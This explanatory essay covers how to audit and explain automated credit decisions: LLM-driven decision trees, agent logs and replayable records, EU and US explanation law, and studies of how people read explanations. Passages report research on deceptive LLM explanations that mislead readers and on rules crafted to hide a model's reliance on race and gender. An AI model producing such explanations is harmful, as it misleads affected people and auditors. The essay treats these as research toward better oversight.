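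Running the tree in code also makes corrections reliable. Gao and colleagues describe an advert for a seaweed supplement that promised to make people taller. The rule bans such claims but exempts text about children's development. The model had correctly found the claim but then answered, with a probability of 51%, that the text was about a child. A reviewer could change that answer and rerun the tree, which then reported a violation. In Somov and colleagues' experiments, correcting a checklist often had no effect, whereas here the code has to use the corrected answer.

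The arrangement doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are right, or that each answer depends on what its question is about. The model could answer "yes" to the question about debt because of the applicant's address. The lender can check this, as with the concept score for "red wings", by changing the debt and the address separately and asking the question again each time.

Small error rates also add up along a path. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get every answer on a six-question path right only 74% of the time.

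A question's meaning can change even when its wording doesn't. Gao and colleagues asked two models the same question about the same 5,243 cases, and one answered "yes" 199 times while the other did so 2,156 times. A tree they had built around the first model's answers was right only 47.9% of the time when the second model answered its questions. A lender that switches to a newer language model could therefore change many of its decisions even if the tree stays the same.

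## What an audit record can establish, and what readers make of it

When code runs the lender's tree, it can save every question and answer. Companies keep such records so that an auditor, a court or a rejected applicant can look into a decision long afterwards. Most are logs, which list events in the order they happened. But an event can be part of the process that led to a decision without affecting the outcome. The log for applicant 2 would include the clean payment record, although the decision would have been the same without it.

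### Logs and provenance records

A provenance record adds links between events. PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, covers links among entities (such as a credit report), activities (such as one run of a program) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). A PROV record might link a run of the tree to the application it *used* and the decision it *generated*, and link that decision to the application it *was derived from*.

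This helps an auditor find out which version of a file the lender used, or who was in charge. Applicant 1 can't learn from it whether the missed payment or the high debt led to the rejection, since the application contains both. A more detailed record could list each fact as a separate entity, but "was derived from" would still be an assertion by whoever wrote the record. The standard doesn't require anyone to test that assertion by changing the application and running the program again.

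Buneman, Khanna and Tan introduced why-provenance, a database concept that a program can calculate, in *Why and Where* (2001). Why-provenance explains a row in a query's result by listing its witnesses, which are sets of stored records that are enough to put the row there. Suppose the lender keeps one table of people with missed payments and another of people with high debt, and a query lists everyone who appears in either. Applicant 1 has two minimal witnesses, each a single record from one of the tables. These match the applicant's two minimal sufficient reasons, and neither the witnesses nor the reasons show which problem the program checked first.

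Records are harder to design for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps by looking things up and running other programs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports that outcome. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. The review covered 71 works and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from evidence to outcome, and few reports of records protected against tampering.

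A record can also have the right format and be false. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) introduced one defect at a time into three invented decision records, producing 164 faulty versions. A standard format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and none of the others. It accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the limits were all empty. Brandes designed stricter checks, but a false record passes those too, because nothing inside a record can prove that it matches what happened. Protecting a log from later changes doesn't solve this, since the company that writes the log can leave things out from the start.

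### Four levels of record

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, asks what a company would have to record for someone to work out afterwards which step of an agent's run caused a decision. The answer is a specification with four levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What the company keeps | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Filed documentation | a general description of the system, and whatever logs the company chooses | monitor the system as a whole |
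| 1. Reconstructable sequence | every step of the run in order, with its inputs and outputs, and the rule that produced the final decision | see what happened in one run |
| 2. Replayable run | also the random numbers, the model's probabilities, the software and hardware versions, and the outside data as they were at the time | rerun the decision with one step changed |
| 3. Contestable attribution | also a complete record across all the companies involved, kept as long as the documentation, with the uncertainty of each estimated effect | dispute a claim about the cause |

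Mahale says that most monitoring tools for agents already provide level 1. The important jump is to level 2, as an example shows.

### Replaying one decision

Suppose the lender hands the whole job to an agent. For applicant 3, the log has four entries: payments (none missed), debt (low), address (Mill Street) and decision (decline). The applicant suspects that the address was the reason.

The log shows that the agent looked up the address before it decided, but it also looked up the payments and the debt. To tell whether the address affected the decision, we need to know how the agent produced the word "decline". A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the probability of "decline" is 60% for this applicant on Mill Street and would be 20% if the applicant lived on Park Street. The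 program draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "decline" if the number is below the probability.

| Number drawn | Decision on Mill Street | Decision on Park Street | Did the address make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | decline | decline | no |
| 0.35 | decline | approve | yes |
| 0.70 | approve | approve | no |

The first two rows produce the same log unless the log includes the number. Without the number, the lender can only estimate whether the address was a but-for cause of this rejection. The chance that it was is two-thirds, because two-thirds of the numbers below 0.6 are above 0.2. If the lender saved the number and it was 0.35, replaying the decision with Park Street gives "approve", which shows that the address was a but-for cause.

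Rerunning the agent once with new random numbers would not settle it. Suppose the lender changed only the greeting in the applicant's letter, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The rerun would still have a 40% chance of ending in approval. If it did, the greeting would look like the cause. Mahale proves that, in a four-step example, a step with no connection to the outcome gets exactly the same score as the decisive step on every run if the later steps draw new numbers. If they reuse the recorded numbers, the unconnected step always scores zero.

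Rerunning the agent many times with each address would show that it uses addresses in general, since it would decline about 60% of the time on one street and 20% on the other. But the reruns would need the same version of the model and the same data, and level 1 doesn't guarantee that anyone has kept them.

The lender's original tree is much easier to replay because it involves no chance. The lender needs only the application and the right version of the tree. A replay can also hold later steps at their recorded results, which is how Mahale measures a step's direct effect. Holding the debt question fixed in the same way showed that applicant 1's missed payment was an actual cause under Halpern's definition.

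### What a replay can miss

A replay can show no effect for a step that influenced the outcome. In Mahale's four-step example, the agent looks up a fact, a later step usually acts on that fact, and the outcome is a score that depends equally on both. About one time in ten, the later step does the opposite of what the fact suggests. In those cases, changing the fact raises one half of the score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. If we hold the later step fixed, the score does change. An auditor who sees no effect needs to check whether two effects have cancelled out.

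A zero can also mean that the test changed nothing. Mahale's method usually replaces the action at a step with one drawn at random from those the agent might have taken. The lender's tree always gives the same answer to the same question, so a new draw would never change the answer, and someone has to set a different one deliberately.

Replaying a language model exactly is hard in practice. Mahale describes an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who ran one prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different responses. The responses were identical for the first 102 words or parts of words. They then differed because the server grouped requests differently depending on how busy it was, which slightly changed the arithmetic. Special software removed the differences, but a replay may still fail on another type of chip or a later version of the software. Some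 steps, such as sending a payment, can't be repeated.

The saved random numbers may not be enough either. A changed step alters the model's probabilities for the words that follow, so the same random number can pick a different word even when the probabilities change only modestly. In simulations of such modest changes with 100,000 possible words, reusing the number led to the same word as little as 0.4% of the time. A better method matched 82% of the time, but it needs the model's probabilities from the original run, which take a lot of space to store. Both methods reproduce the original run perfectly, but the answer to "what would have happened?" can depend on which one the auditor uses.

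People can also disagree about which step to blame. Jaineet Shah's earlier method picks the last step that still affects the outcome, which is roughly where the outcome became inevitable. Mahale's picks the step whose own action made the most difference. On the four-step example, the two methods picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Both answers are reasonable, so a company that reports a cause has to say which question it was answering.

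No company has tried the specification yet. Mahale planned an experiment to test whether ordinary monitoring tools identify the steps that caused a decision, but had no live system to run it on. The argument that a sequence of events isn't enough to show what caused a decision doesn't depend on that experiment. It is unknown how often the difference between sequence and cause would matter in real systems.

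### Evidence of an internal state in the wording of a text

Each call to the language model is a single step in an agent's record, and the company has to store that record separately from the text that people see. In *Towards Computational Provenance*, Belay (2026) tries to make the text itself carry evidence of what happened inside the model.

The experiment uses small networks that do arithmetic on four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. They have to pass through two internal states on the way to the answer *y*:

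- *z*₂ = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 16
- *z*₃ = (5*z*₂ + *d*) mod 16
- *y* = *z*₃ mod 8

"Mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. For the inputs 1, 1, 2 and 1, *z*₂ is 4, *z*₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. If Belay changes *z*₂ to 12, *z*₃ becomes 13, but the answer is still 5. Two different sets of intermediate values therefore lead to the same answer to the same question.

A monitoring program records which *z*₂ the network used and signs the record with a secret key. A second program then writes a short report with 24 places where it chooses among eight interchangeable words, such as "Here", "Now" and "Briefly". Each value of *z*₂ makes a different half of the words slightly more likely. A detector can identify the value from the pattern across eight reports, though no single word reveals it. In the final tests, the detector identified the right value for both routes in all 128 pairs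 of runs, for each of two kinds of network.

Belay acknowledges that the designers forced each network to use these states, and that the reports had a fixed meaning and a small vocabulary. Nobody has tested whether the pattern survives paraphrasing. Belay also trained three other networks only to give the right answer, and they always did. But simple probes of one network's internal activity recovered *z*₂ at most 23.8% of the time, so there was no clear state to report.

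The method also requires trust in the monitoring program and the keys. A separate program, rather than the network that calculated the answer, chooses the words from the signed record, and a dishonest company with the keys could make that program produce any pattern. Belay acknowledges that a signed record stored beside the text would be simpler and stronger evidence. The wording is more useful only when the text is separated from its records.

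### What the law asks for

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The main judgment on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The information she later got from the credit agency suggested that her credit was very good, which can't have been the reason for the refusal.

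The court decided she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

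This comes close to requiring a causal account. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story about some other procedure, and a statement about how different data would change the result is a claim about an intervention on the model's inputs. For applicant 2, "you would have been approved with less debt" would be true and short. Applicant 1 needs to hear that fixing either problem alone would not have helped.

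The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Mahale points out that neither covers how the system produced its output. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may matter most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help.

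The other rule, the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to log events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A lender could therefore comply with a log that doesn't show which step led to a rejection. Mahale adds that companies must keep the logs for at least six months, but the technical documentation for ten years.

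Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which a later amendment left unchanged according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But that amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Article 12 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Mahale concludes that for sixteen months people have a right to an explanation while nobody has a duty under the Act to keep the records behind it. The amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and it exempts most systems already on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't yet cover its system.

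In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an application to give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

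For points scores, the commentary allows several ways of picking the reasons. One is to list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Another uses the average of all applicants. These can disagree. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for income and 3 for credit history:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
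|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Credit history | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is in income when compared with those who barely passed (4 points against 2), but in credit history when compared with everyone (3 points against 2). Both notices would be lawful and accurate about the numbers, but the applicant would probably assume that the first reason listed is the most important.

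The commentary has a stricter rule for factors that lead to automatic denial, such as a past bankruptcy in some systems. If such a factor led to the rejection, the lender must name it. The payment question in the lender's original tree works this way, so applicant 1 should hear about the missed payment. A notice based on SHAP scores would give the debt equal weight. But even with the correct notice, the applicant wouldn't learn that the debt will lead to another rejection.

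| Rule | What a person or auditor gets | Kind of account |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | the procedure and principles actually applied | understandable, and true to the process |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the system's role and the decision's main elements | understandable, without the system's workings |
| AI Act, Article 12 | logs of relevant events | neither causes nor reasons |
| US Regulation B | the specific principal reasons | main reasons, from factors actually considered |

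None of these rules requires a record that someone can replay. A lender that uses a small decision tree could easily meet all of them, but one that uses an agent may be unable to check that the agent's stated reasons are right.

### What readers make of explanations

An explanation can be true and still not help its readers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features, and people saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well. The predictions were the same in every version.

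People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. The model got the prices of some unusual apartments badly wrong, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes than people who couldn't. The researchers think the extra information overloaded the people who saw it.

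This result is consistent with the asthma case, where readable models helped experts find a dangerous rule. Those experts inspected a model at length before anyone used it, while the experiment's participants made one estimate after another. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when a busy loan officer sees a readable model beside every application.

A language model's written steps are even harder to interpret. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) used counterfactual tests to measure which steps in a reasoning text influenced a later step. They then asked people to pick the influential step from several options. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where people largely agreed, the majority's answer was right only 42% of the time. Readers may have been judging which step logically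 supports the later one, and a model's computation needn't follow the logic of its text. The written steps often don't affect the model's answer, but if readers do judge by logic, they can misread the causes in a trace even when the steps affect it.

Explanations can also make people trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, then wrote rules that reproduced its decisions with high fidelity but used more acceptable features. People with legal training were far more willing to trust the model after reading those rules than after reading rules that mentioned race and gender. Checking only the rules' fidelity to the model would not have protected these readers.

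An explanation may not need any content to have this effect. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people food recommendations with a real explanation, an empty one or none. People trusted the system about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference, so this result is only suggestive.

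Language models can write such explanations easily and fluently. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy shrank when the researchers changed the explanations to express the model's own uncertainty.

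Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately deceptive explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*. A model labelled news headlines true or false. Its deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than its honest ones did, and misled people more than a wrong label with no explanation. But people found explanations less credible when the logic was invalid, so they weren't accepting whatever they read.

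Although these studies measured different things and none tested rejected borrowers, together they are good evidence that a lender can't judge a notice by asking applicants whether they find it convincing. A better test would ask applicants what they would have to change to get the loan, then run the tree with those changes.

### When people give reasons afterwards

One reply is that human decision-makers are no better. In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The researchers sometimes secretly handed people the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Many who missed a swap gave reasons that applied only to the face in their hand, such as liking its earrings, which can't have been why they chose the other face.

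A loan officer might be as wrong as software about why they rejected an applicant, so it would be unfair to demand perfect reasons from the software while accepting any reason from the officer. The experiment is a reason to doubt after-the-fact explanations from both.

Courts already doubt reasons that public bodies give after the fact. Brandes describes a 2020 decision in which the US Supreme Court confirmed that judges should assess an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. This rule stops officials from inventing better grounds once someone complains and gives the person affected something definite to challenge, but it doesn't prove that the stated grounds motivated the officials.

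The lender could follow the same rule by committing to the reasons for each decision when it makes the decision. It can also replay a program's decision, unlike a loan officer's, but only if it saved what the replay needs at the time, because nobody can recover a random number that the program never stored.
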